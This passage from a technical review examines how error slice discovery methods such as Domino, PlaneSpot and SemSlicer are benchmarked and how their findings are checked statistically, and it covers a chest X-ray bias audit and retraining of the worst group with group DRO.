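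The ranking changed with trained models. On photographs, CLIP was no better than BiT, so training on text gave no measurable advantage in finding the slices. Both scored nearly 15 points higher than the trained model's own embedding. CLIP's lead over the model's own embedding was much smaller on correlation slices, and on X-ray correlation slices the model's own embedding was competitive. A model that relies on a spurious attribute has to encode it, but it may encode very little about a rare or mislabeled subclass.

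Eyuboglu and colleagues compared clustering methods by giving them all the same text-based embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture scored 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method, GEORGE. More than half the settings are correlation slices, where the plain confusion matrix can beat Domino, so the overall recovery rate is little help in deciding whether an auditor needs a mixture model for a strong spurious correlation. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, regardless of the embedding.

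### When a correct answer scores zero

Scores were often lower with trained models than with synthetic ones. Two likely reasons are that the accuracy gaps were smaller and that a trained network can have weaknesses nobody planted. Suppose experimenters plant a slice of smiling people, and the network also does badly on blurred photographs, which the dataset doesn't label. A method that returns the blurred photographs has found a real error slice, but that slice scores close to zero. Because only the best match counts, this lowers the method's result only when such weaknesses fill the few places on its list and leave no room for the smiling people.

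The planted label can also be too broad. A network may seem to fail on elephants with people when it fails only on some of them, such as elephants that people are riding. A method that returns only this smaller group identifies the failure more accurately, but a score that requires good coverage of the planted slice will count it as a miss.

The 36% may therefore understate how often Domino finds something real. The synthetic models avoid this problem, but their errors are unlike a network's because, within the slice, they are equally likely to misclassify any image of a given class, however hard it is.

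### What ten examples can hide

Precision-at-10 can also make a method look much better than it is. Suppose a planted slice has 300 test images, and a method returns a slice of 400. Nine of its ten highest-ranked images belong to the planted slice, so its precision-at-10 is 0.9. But only 40 of the 400 images belong to the planted slice, so the precision of the whole returned slice is 10%, and the method has missed 260 of the 300 planted images.

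*CB-SLICE* tested Domino and HiBug2 on the errors of an ordinary network on Waterbirds. HiBug2 first names attributes and then looks for combinations on which the model does badly. Domino's precision was 0.53 on the top ten images but 0.05 on the whole matched slice, while HiBug2's was 0.25 on both. An auditor who only looks at a few typical images might therefore prefer Domino, but HiBug2 would be better for relabeling or retraining on the whole slice.

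High precision also doesn't show that the returned examples represent the whole slice. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* describes a case in the Domino paper where the planted slice was people wearing glasses and the returned images showed men wearing glasses. Every image belonged to the slice, but an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model performed poorly on images of men.

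Measured accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method could return only the 10% the model gets wrong. The returned slice would have perfect precision, but the model would appear to fail on all photographs of zebras with people. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that do badly on a discovered slice often do not do badly on the complete slice for the same concept. The user study instructions in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) explain that a figure for all photographs of tennis rackets without people is much more informative than one for 20 returned images.

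*GH-ESD* (2025) explains why researchers mostly report precision rather than recall. A method may split one planted slice into several or merge several into one, so recall depends on the rule for matching them. Suppose a planted slice has 100 images and a method returns two slices of 50, containing 45 and 38 of the planted images. If a match requires 80% precision, only the first slice counts and recall is 45%. If it requires 75%, both count and recall is 83%.

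### SpotCheck and its stricter measures

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* also introduced SpotCheck, a benchmark of simple computer-drawn images. Each image has a plain or speckled background and may contain squares, a rectangle, a circle and some text. In each dataset, six to eight features vary at random between two values, such as whether there is a circle and whether the square is blue or orange. The network has to detect squares.

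SpotCheck planted one to three slices in each of 100 datasets. Five to seven features define each slice, such as striped orange squares with text on a speckled background. A slice with five features covers roughly one image in 32, and one with seven covers roughly one in 128. SpotCheck mislabeled every training image in the slices, and the resulting networks were right on about 99% of the images outside the slices and almost none of those inside. Because so few errors fall outside the planted slices, SpotCheck can count false discoveries, which is impossible when unknown slices may exist.

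A returned slice $\hat{S}_k$ matches a planted slice $S$ if at least 80% of its images belong to $S$. A method has discovered $S$ if its matching slices together contain at least 80% of it:

$$\frac{\big|\big(\bigcup_{k\,:\,\hat{S}_k \text{ matches } S} \hat{S}_k\big) \cap S\big|}{|S|} \;\ge\; 0.8$$

The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that a method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that match no planted slice. Matching slices are counted together because a person could combine them, so a method gets full credit if it returns zebras with people and zebras without people as separate slices.

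The table gives the averages on SpotCheck and on a second benchmark built from real photographs in the MS-COCO collection. Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs.

| Method | SpotCheck: discovery | SpotCheck: false discovery | MS-COCO: discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
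| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false discovery rates are probably too low. The developers left out every dataset in which a method discovered nothing. In the others, they counted only as many returned slices as the method needed to reach its discovery rate, a cutoff that an auditor wouldn't know.

### What makes a slice hard to find

All four methods discovered a smaller share of the slices when a model had more of them, and their false discovery rates rose. This is a concern because the Domino benchmark plants only one weakness per model. Finding only some of a model's weaknesses can do harm, because repairing one often makes the others worse.

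Slices with more defining features, and so fewer images, were harder for every method except Spotlight. All the methods did worse on slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from another network, were more sensitive to the type of feature than the two methods that use the model's own embedding. The Domino benchmark supports using external embeddings, and they may work better on average, but these results suggest they have particular trouble with some types of feature.

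Many of the failures came from merging several planted slices into one. When PlaneSpot missed a planted slice, on average 57% of that slice's images were in a returned slice that combined several planted ones. For Domino the figure was 36%. SpotCheck's developers inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map in the ten cases where merging was worst, and in eight of them they could easily see the planted slices as separate groups. In those eight cases, the embedding had separated the slices and the clustering step had merged them, so a person looking at the map might have done better than the algorithm.

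Each method's discovery rate depended heavily on its settings. Raising Domino's $\gamma$ from 5 to 10 increased its rate from 48% to 72%. PlaneSpot's rose from 57% to 95% when the developers gave the model's confidence a small weight instead of none. Spotlight discovered 88% of the slices when its minimum size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only 48% at 4%. Although their overall rates were equal, the 1% and 2% settings differed in how well they found slices with five, six or seven features. The developers chose the settings using 20 extra datasets whose planted slices they knew. Auditors don't know the slices in advance, so they should expect lower rates than those in the table.

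### How realistic the planted slices are

It is unusual for a network to learn wrong labels for every member of a group. SpotCheck's developers tried less extreme ways to plant slices in 50 datasets. When they randomly flipped labels in the slices at a rate of 50%, the networks learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 of the datasets. At 30%, the highest rate in the Domino benchmark, this happened in only five. When they removed the slices from the training data, the networks did not do clearly worse on them in any of the 50. These images were simple, and leaving a group out of the training data may still create an error slice in real photographs, which vary in many more ways.

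The MS-COCO benchmark was a partial check on realism. The networks had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. The developers again used wrong labels, but real photographs gave them less control. They discarded 25 of 90 cases because the network did not learn all the intended weaknesses. They required a gap of at least 20 points in recall, the share of target objects that the network detects. They also lowered both matching thresholds from 80% to 50%.

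Even with these easier thresholds, PlaneSpot, the best method, discovered fewer than half of the planted slices. Spotlight fell from 79% on the drawn images to 14% on the photographs, and Domino overtook it, partly because Domino uses CLIP, which is better suited to photographs than to drawings. The number of slices and their specificity again affected recovery when the developers varied one and held the other fixed. Domino did better than PlaneSpot with a single broad slice but worse with several slices. The networks probably also had weaknesses that nobody had planted, so the developers could not calculate false discovery rates for the photographs.

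### Newer comparisons

Researchers still use both benchmarks. For example, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) tests its method on both. The most detailed recent comparison is in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, whose 886 tasks come from the Domino benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10 first and average precision second, both as percentages. Average precision takes the method's whole ranking into account.

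| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 / 21.8 | 18.1 / 14.3 | 29.4 / 18.8 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 / 28.9 | 28.7 / 16.4 | 43.2 / 22.7 |
| Domino | 36.2 / 29.9 | 52.5 / 37.7 | 51.7 / 31.3 |
| MCSD | 47.4 / 40.3 | 61.1 / 52.4 | 60.6 / 38.4 |

PlaneSpot ranked first on SpotCheck but last on the Domino benchmark. Poor settings for PlaneSpot may explain part of this, but the benchmarks also measure different things. SpotCheck often has several slices per model and requires a method to cover most of each one, while the Domino benchmark has one weakness per model and scores only how well a method's ranking matches it. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another.

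Eyuboglu and colleagues found rare slices the hardest, but here Domino and MCSD both did worst on correlation slices. Scores on correlation slices are also the hardest to interpret, because randomly chosen images can score fairly well when the correlation is weak. Average precision was lower than precision-at-10 in every case, by 22 points for MCSD on noisy labels. The newest method thus has the same weakness as the older ones, in that its top ten examples are much purer than the rest of its ranking.

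MCSD's developers object to planted slices in general, because a benchmark built from existing labels misses any failure that the labels don't describe. They propose scoring slices by compactness instead, which requires no labels. Compactness ranked the four methods in the same order as precision-at-10 for rare and noisy-label slices, but it put Spotlight ahead of Domino for correlation slices. Compactness cannot replace planted slices, because a compact group of images may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

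None of these benchmarks measures recovery after a distribution shift. The Domino benchmark draws all its data from one distribution. SpotCheck scores each method on the same images the method searched, so its results don't show whether a slice carries over even to new images. *CB-SLICE* removes an existing shift. The official validation set of Waterbirds lacks the training data's link between bird and background, and *CB-SLICE* replaces it with a sample of the training data to keep information about the groups from leaking into the choice of model. That is sensible for an audit at the source, where nobody would have a validation set without the link. To test prediction, experimenters would have to search for slices in data from one source and then check whether the model fails on the same slices in data from another.

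## Describing a slice and checking it on fresh data

A slice discovery method returns sets of examples, but an auditor needs a claim, such as "the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain". To turn a set into a claim, someone has to describe what the examples in the set share and then show that the model also does worse on other examples that fit the description.

### The worst of 25 clusters

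As the earlier example of 50 random subsets showed, the worst of many groups can look bad by chance. The same happens if a model errs on 10% of everything and an auditor sorts 1,000 validation images into 25 clusters of 40 without looking at the errors. Any one cluster has a 4.2% probability of containing at least eight errors instead of the expected four, so the probability that at least one of the 25 does is roughly

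$$1 - (1 - 0.042)^{25} \approx 66\%.$$

The worst cluster will therefore typically show an error rate of about 20%, twice the true rate. This is selection error, and an ordinary significance test on the worst cluster does not catch it. *FreaAI* (2021) describes a tool for finding weak slices in tables of data, which tests each slice with the hypergeometric distribution. If the model is right on $K$ of $N$ records overall and on $k$ of the $n$ records in the slice, the probability of a result at least this bad by chance is

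$$p = \sum_{x=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With $N = 1000$, $K = 900$, $n = 40$ and $k = 32$, this gives about 4%, which is below the tool's 5% threshold.

In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculate that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 25 tests have a 72% chance. Their tool, Slice Finder, searches tables for slices such as "men in Germany" and treats each one as a hypothesis. It corrects for the number of tests with a procedure called α-investing, in which each test uses up part of an allowance for false alarms and each discovery restores some of it.

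Slice Finder also requires a minimum effect size, because a trivial difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough dataset. The effect size is the difference in average loss between the slice and the rest, divided by the typical spread of the individual losses. Applied to plain errors, a slice with a 20% error rate against 10% elsewhere has an effect size of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.10}{\sqrt{0.16 + 0.09}} \approx 0.28.$$

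By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An auditor who required a medium effect would therefore throw out a slice on which the model makes twice as many mistakes.

Correcting for the number of slices is enough if the slices were fixed before anyone looked at the errors, but not for methods like Domino, which use the errors to form the clusters. The model in the example makes 100 errors, and a method that gave errors enough weight could put 40 of them into a cluster of their own. That cluster would have an error rate of 100% and would still look significant after correcting for 25 tests, even though the model has no weak spots.

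### Discovering on one split and testing on another

The remedy is the held-out test described earlier. The auditor searches one random part of the labelled data for slices, freezes the slicing functions and measures accuracy on the other part. Even a real gap will usually shrink somewhat in this test, because chance probably also lowered the top-ranked slice's measured accuracy in the data used for the search.

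The frozen function must not use the model's predictions, and the definition by Eyuboglu and colleagues already excludes them. If it also used the predictions, it would sort new errors into the error slice just as the search did, and the gap would reappear on fresh data even if the errors were completely random.

The auditor also has to choose what to compare the slice with. Eyuboglu and colleagues use the rest of the data, whereas *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* uses the whole population, including the slice. If a slice makes up 40% of the data, a 10-point gap from the rest is a 6-point gap from the whole.

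An auditor who tests several slices still needs a correction, but only for the slices that reach the second part. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false alarm, which may be too strict for a long list. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the false flagging rate, the expected proportion of wrongly flagged subgroups, although its guarantee holds only approximately in finite samples.

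*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) also tests many subgroups on held-out data. In one example, it flags a subgroup only if its disparity is clearly above 0.05, which excludes gaps that are real but negligible. These methods can test a discovered slice like any other subgroup once the slicing function is frozen.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the true error rate is 10% outside a slice and 20% inside it. If the rest of the data is large enough to treat its error rate as known, the number of fresh slice members needed is about

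$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0 = 0.1$ and $p_1 = 0.2$. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the significance threshold, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The table uses one-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction. The last column assumes that the slice covers 4% of the data, as a cluster of 40 in 1,000 does.

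| Slices tested | Fresh slice members needed | Fresh labelled images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 107 | 2,700 |
| 25 | 144 | 3,600 |

Even a single test on 40 fresh members would miss this gap 44% of the time. The auditor would need about 340 members to show that the gap exceeds 5 points rather than zero. Many published slices are smaller than this, so a failed confirmation often means only that the sample was too small.

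A good description of a slice can greatly reduce the labelling needed to test it. An auditor who suspects that a detector fails on stop signs in snow can photograph stop signs in snow instead of labelling thousands of random street scenes to find a few.

### Names from captions, reports and language models

Domino and the failure-direction method name a slice by scoring ready-made captions, and Kim and colleagues extract keywords from generated captions. Hospitals can also take descriptions from the radiologists' reports that come with most X-rays.

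Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use these reports to find slices as well as to name them. They embed each X-ray, its report and a short text version of its metadata with BioMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. They join the embeddings, shorten them and run Domino's mixture on the result. To name a slice, they compare its words with those in the reports and metadata of correctly classified patients from the same class. A word $t$ gets the score

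$$DS(t) = \mu_{\text{err}}(t) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(t),$$

where each $\mu$ is the word's average TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in the collection. As a check, they test whether the word's embedding is closer to the images in the error slice than to the correctly classified ones.

Their experiments used planted slices in MIMIC-CXR. In each of 100 runs per failure type, they trained a network on 1,000 images and searched 300 test images, 20% of which belonged to the planted slice. The table gives the average precision-at-10 for the best of up to five slices. The last row uses no clustering and gives the share of all misclassified images that belonged to the planted slice.

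| Input to the search | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| No clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The 0.909 is less impressive than it looks, because an auditor could have found the problem by computing accuracy for each view. The rare slice consisted of lateral views, and the metadata record the view. With noisy labels, image clustering was no better than listing all the errors, and with metadata alone more than half the runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of slice members in the test set. In one preliminary run, clustering only the errors within each class more than doubled precision for every input except metadata alone.

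The names were better than these scores suggest. For the correlation slice, which involved medical devices, the top words included "tube" and "line". For the noisy-label slice of frontal views, the word was "portable", because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays of patients who cannot stand. An auditor who took the word literally might blame the machine. A name chosen by word frequency can merely correlate with the weakness, and it doesn't show how often the model fails on all the patients whose reports contain the word.

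### Fifteen people, sixty slices

In most papers on slice discovery, the developers describe what a few images from each slice have in common but don't test the description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson and colleagues tested whether such descriptions are true. They fine-tuned a network to recognise objects in MS-COCO photographs and planted no errors, so any weaknesses were the network's own. They computed 60 slices of photographs showing an airplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20, four per object. The other 20 were a baseline of randomly chosen errors, like those a developer might look through without a tool.

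The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. For context, they first saw 40 random photographs of the object. They then saw the slice's top 20 images, with the model's errors outlined in red. Participants wrote down one group on which they thought the model did worse, selected the images that matched their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, and the study produced 180 hypotheses in total.

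To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues ranked the photographs of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched it. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 photographs closest to a plain caption such as "a photo of broccoli". They included only the 136 hypotheses for which they could find at least 15 matching photographs.

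| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random errors, but about half of the PlaneSpot hypotheses were wrong. The 35% for random errors means that people can find some real weaknesses without any algorithm.

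The most important result is that hypotheses from more coherent slices were correct barely more often than others. For the two algorithms, the correlation between the number of matching images, out of 20, and correctness was only 0.06. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. A slice can be perfectly coherent and still suggest a group on which the model does not underperform, as in the earlier zebra example.

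The study is too small to rule out a modest link between coherence and accuracy. With about 85 hypotheses, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.15 to 0.27. Accuracy measured on 15 to 40 photographs is also noisy, which would make any real correlation look weaker. But the result still shows that coherence cannot replace a test on fresh examples.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. A single auditor's description is therefore only one of several plausible hypotheses, so it may be worth asking a few people and testing all their answers. Doctors reading X-rays might agree more often than students looking at everyday photographs, but nobody in this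 study had specialist knowledge of the images.

### The search for matching images can bias the test

CLIP tends to rank typical, unobstructed views of an object first, and these are usually easy to recognise. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 top-ranked photographs but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each group with another CLIP-selected sample. When they used the whole class for comparison, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%.

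They also tried ranking images by how much better they fit the hypothesis than the plain caption. In a trial of five hypotheses, 75% of the images found this way were real matches, compared with 48% under the original ranking. The matches were also harder, and the model was right on 30% of them, compared with 47% before. With the new ranking, 68% of all the hypotheses counted as correct. Domino scored higher than PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot higher than random errors, under all three approaches, but the absolute percentages depend heavily on how the test images were found.

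### Collecting the whole group

One can avoid this problem by collecting every example in the dataset that fits the description, whether the model got it right or wrong. Yang, Hong and colleagues call this semantic data slicing in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, and their tool SemSlicer does it for text. Suppose a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier often misjudges comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment about immigrants from Saudi Arabia. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for "location" found only 6% of the sentences about location. A long list of related words, written after inspecting 30% of the true examples, found 65%.

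SemSlicer turns the description into a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?". A strong language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) answers it for eight sample texts. Given the question and these eight answers, a smaller, cheaper model then labels every text in the dataset yes or no. For 6,000 comments, this cost about \$1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated \$432 for human annotators.

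Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 26 groups whose members were already known. They scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%, and the average rose to 75.9% when a person edited the questions. Scores ranged from over 90% for hotel reviews about price to about 30% for online comments about men. Some apparent mistakes may have been gaps in the human labels, since the researchers judged that 24 of 40 supposed false positives did belong to their groups.

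The automatically collected groups were imperfect but still good enough for finding weaknesses. According to the known labels, a model did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups. Testing on the collected groups flagged all seven and one other. The measured size of the gap was less reliable. On comments about homosexuality, the toxicity classifier's accuracy was 10.7 points below average for the true group but only 5.7 points below for the collected one, which contained many unrelated comments.

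The false alarm concerned comments about gay people in a set of test cases for hate speech. The model was right on 70.6% of the true group and 63.8% of the group SemSlicer collected. SemSlicer appears to have also collected the comments about trans people, on which the model was right only 53.3% of the time. Merging the two groups completely would give a model accuracy of 62.7% and an F1 score of about 70% for the collected group, close to the reported 63.8% and 69.7%. Mistakes in collecting a group can therefore create a gap as well as hide one, so an auditor should read a sample of the collected examples before trusting the result.

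Reading the selected texts may also show that the description was wrong. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained words like "she". The researcher was interested in power imbalance between the sexes, and a second run with that description gave much more useful groups. Such revisions are sensible, but each one made after seeing the accuracy figures is another round of searching, so the final description needs to be tested on data that played no part in the revisions.

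### Writing the hypotheses first

*GH-ESD* reverses the usual order by generating descriptions first and then looking for examples that fit them. It works on individual objects in an image, so it can test a hypothesis such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some hypotheses from a short description of the task. For others, the method captions regions in a sample of the images, and a language model condenses the captions into recurring attributes and turns those into hypotheses.

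A vision-language model then judges whether each object $u$ fits hypothesis $h$. The matching score compares the model's raw scores $z$ for the answers "yes" and "no":

$$c^{(h)}(u) = \frac{e^{z(\text{yes})}}{e^{z(\text{yes})} + e^{z(\text{no})}}$$

*GH-ESD* keeps the objects with matching scores above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line to the error as a function of the score. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. The idea is that if an attribute causes errors, the model should fail more often on objects that show it more clearly.

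*GH-ESD*'s developers built a benchmark from the errors of four object detectors and one segmentation model. Three researchers defined 21 error slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding their members. On the detection slices, *GH-ESD* reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It scored 0.62 with only the hypotheses from the task description and 0.21 with only those from the captions. A language model classified 74% of *GH-ESD*'s 102 slices as relevant to a true slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666.

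The benchmark is easier than a real audit, however, because the developers replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer. This removes the scattered errors that can make a harmless group look bad by chance. Such errors would probably cause false alarms in the slope test. If a window holds 100 objects with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the model errs on a random 10% of them, the slope has a standard error of about 0.21. It would then exceed 0.2 by chance about one time in six, and taking the steepest of many windows makes a false alarm even more likely.

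The test can also miss a real slice. An X-ray is either a lateral view or it isn't, so all the lateral views might score close to 1. If the model fails on 40% of them, the error rate is high, but the test excludes objects that don't match, so there is no slope to detect. The developers' alternative is safer for an audit. It uses a rank correlation with a significance threshold, and its results remained stable when they corrected for the number of hypotheses. Comparing the error rates of members and non-members on fresh data would also catch the lateral views.

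A clear advantage of the generate-and-verify approach over clustering is that hypotheses from a task description cannot have been fitted to the model's errors, so correcting for the number of hypotheses is enough. But the search cannot find a weakness that neither a person nor the language model proposed. The caption-based hypotheses are meant to reduce this problem, but they cover only what the captions mention.

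In a repair experiment, the developers gave extra weight to training images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 27.2 to 33.6 on bicycles, compared with 28.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on all the bicycle images.

### Labelling members a few at a time

Sometimes an auditor has a few failures that seem related but can't describe the connection precisely enough for a search. For this case, Zhang and colleagues propose active slice discovery, the procedure they used to compare sparse and raw features. A small classifier repeatedly selects an example, and the auditor labels whether it belongs to the slice.

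In experiments on a dataset of toxic comments, the most effective strategy was to ask for membership labels on the examples the classifier was least certain about. This beat random selection and strategies that selected for variety. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available labels. The 2% figure is from the "disagree" slice, where the neural network used 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

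The number of labels a slice needs depends on what defines the slice. A few hundred were enough for comments that mention women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary. With the simpler linear classifier, results for the slices based on "disagree" and "sad" reactions hardly improved over the first 1,000 labels. Those reactions come from readers, and the comments that provoke them may have few words in common.

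The experiments used the dataset's existing membership labels, so the simulated auditor always labelled examples correctly. A real auditor following a vague hunch would be less consistent. The labelled examples are also unsuitable for measuring the model's error rate on the slice, because the classifier selected borderline cases for labelling. To measure that rate, the auditor should apply the finished classifier to fresh data and check a random sample of the examples it selects.

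### An audit of chest X-ray models

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used slice discovery to investigate why chest X-ray models diagnose some diseases more accurately in men and others more accurately in women. Earlier studies had found that this gap persisted even when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women. A previous study had found no support for the suggestion that breast tissue causes the gap by obscuring part of the image.

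Olesen and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumothorax in CXR-14 and CheXpert, using one image per patient and equal numbers of men and women. They repeated the training on ten random splits of each dataset. To help interpret the slices, they kept the images with chest drain labels out of the training data (3,543 pneumothorax cases from CXR-14 and 972 images with and without pneumothorax from CheXpert).

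To find slices, they added a small layer to the trained network that reduces its embedding to 128 numbers and trained only that layer on the diagnosis. Unlike principal component analysis, this tends to keep the information that matters for the prediction. They then fitted Gaussian mixtures separately to patients with and without the disease, so that each cluster contained only one type of error. They ranked the clusters by the Brier score,

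$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of disease and $y_i$ is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the others. Accuracy depends on where one sets the threshold for a positive diagnosis, but the Brier score doesn't. To keep a few bad images from putting a tiny cluster at the top, they resampled each cluster many times and picked the one whose score was high even at the lower end of its range. This penalises small clusters but doesn't remove selection error, because the resampling reuses the same images.

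The best and worst slices contained different proportions of chest drains, which suggested that the networks were using drains as evidence of pneumothorax, as earlier research had found. (One sentence in the results reverses the direction, apparently by mistake.) The drain labels confirmed that the networks were relying on drains. In both datasets, they gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to patients with drains, whether or not they had the disease and regardless of sex. The networks performed poorly on pneumothorax patients without a drain and, in CheXpert, on patients with healthy lungs and a drain.

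Olesen and colleagues then asked whether drains could also explain the gap between the sexes. Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had a drain but only 14.7% of the women. Among those with pneumothorax, the shares were almost equal, at 50.5% and 50.2%. A crude calculation shows how much this could matter. A model that did nothing but detect drains would have an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.505 - 0.230) \approx 0.64$$

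for men and 0.68 for women. The model would be less accurate for men without using any information about sex.

To test this explanation, they compared the AUC for men and women in CheXpert twice, once with the natural distribution of drains and once with drains equally common in both sexes. The difference was significant in the first comparison (p < 0.001) but not in the second (p > 0.1). This test provides much stronger evidence than the contents of the slices because it changes the suspected cause and checks whether the gap changes too.

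It still isn't proof. A non-significant difference may be real but too small for the test to detect, and the ten splits share many of the same images, which makes the p-values hard to interpret. The best and worst slices also differed in the patients' other diseases, and the researchers didn't investigate this further. Non-experts provided many of the drain labels, and the dataset leaves out images the labellers disagreed on.

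For atelectasis, the partial collapse of lung tissue, the search revealed a new possible cause of errors: heart-monitor cables. Olesen and colleagues noticed the cables while looking through the best and worst slices, then labelled 100 random images from each slice. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of images from the worst slice and 10% from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% from the worst slice and 99% from the best. The networks thus seem to treat cables as a sign of the disease. The search also greatly reduced the labelling needed, because 400 images were enough to produce a specific hypothesis.

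But the evidence is weaker for cables than for drains. The 400 images come only from the extreme slices, so they don't show how often the networks fail across all patients with cables. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the gap between men and women in atelectasis, but they didn't test this by repeating the balanced comparison.

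## Retraining for the worst inferred cluster

Automatic retraining on inferred clusters is meant to repair the model without requiring a description of the slice. It usually uses group DRO, which researchers developed for groups with recorded labels.

### How group DRO works

Group DRO computes the average loss within each group $g$, which has $n_g$ examples, and minimises the largest:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

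*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that a low worst-group loss limits the damage from any change in the groups' proportions. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A low worst-group loss doesn't protect against changes in the examples within a group, such as those caused by a new scanner.

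Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an example from a randomly chosen group, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model, scaling the usual update by $q_g$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses that stay at 0.2 and 1.2. With $\eta = 0.01$, after 100 draws from each, the second group has $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the first, or 73% of the total. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

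This is harder with large networks, which can fit every training example perfectly. The training loss is then zero in every group, so there is no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent a perfect fit, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Waterbirds: standard | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: standard | CelebA: group DRO |
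|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Small groups also overfit more. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group and 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group of size $n_g$, which makes training focus more on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

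A simpler option is to sample every group equally often. This came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but failed on the sentence pairs of MNLI, where it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, group DRO also corrected models more strongly than retraining only the last layer, though it took longer. On one toy dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about 50%, but lowered it somewhat on the majority groups.

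### Why standard training gives up on a rare subclass

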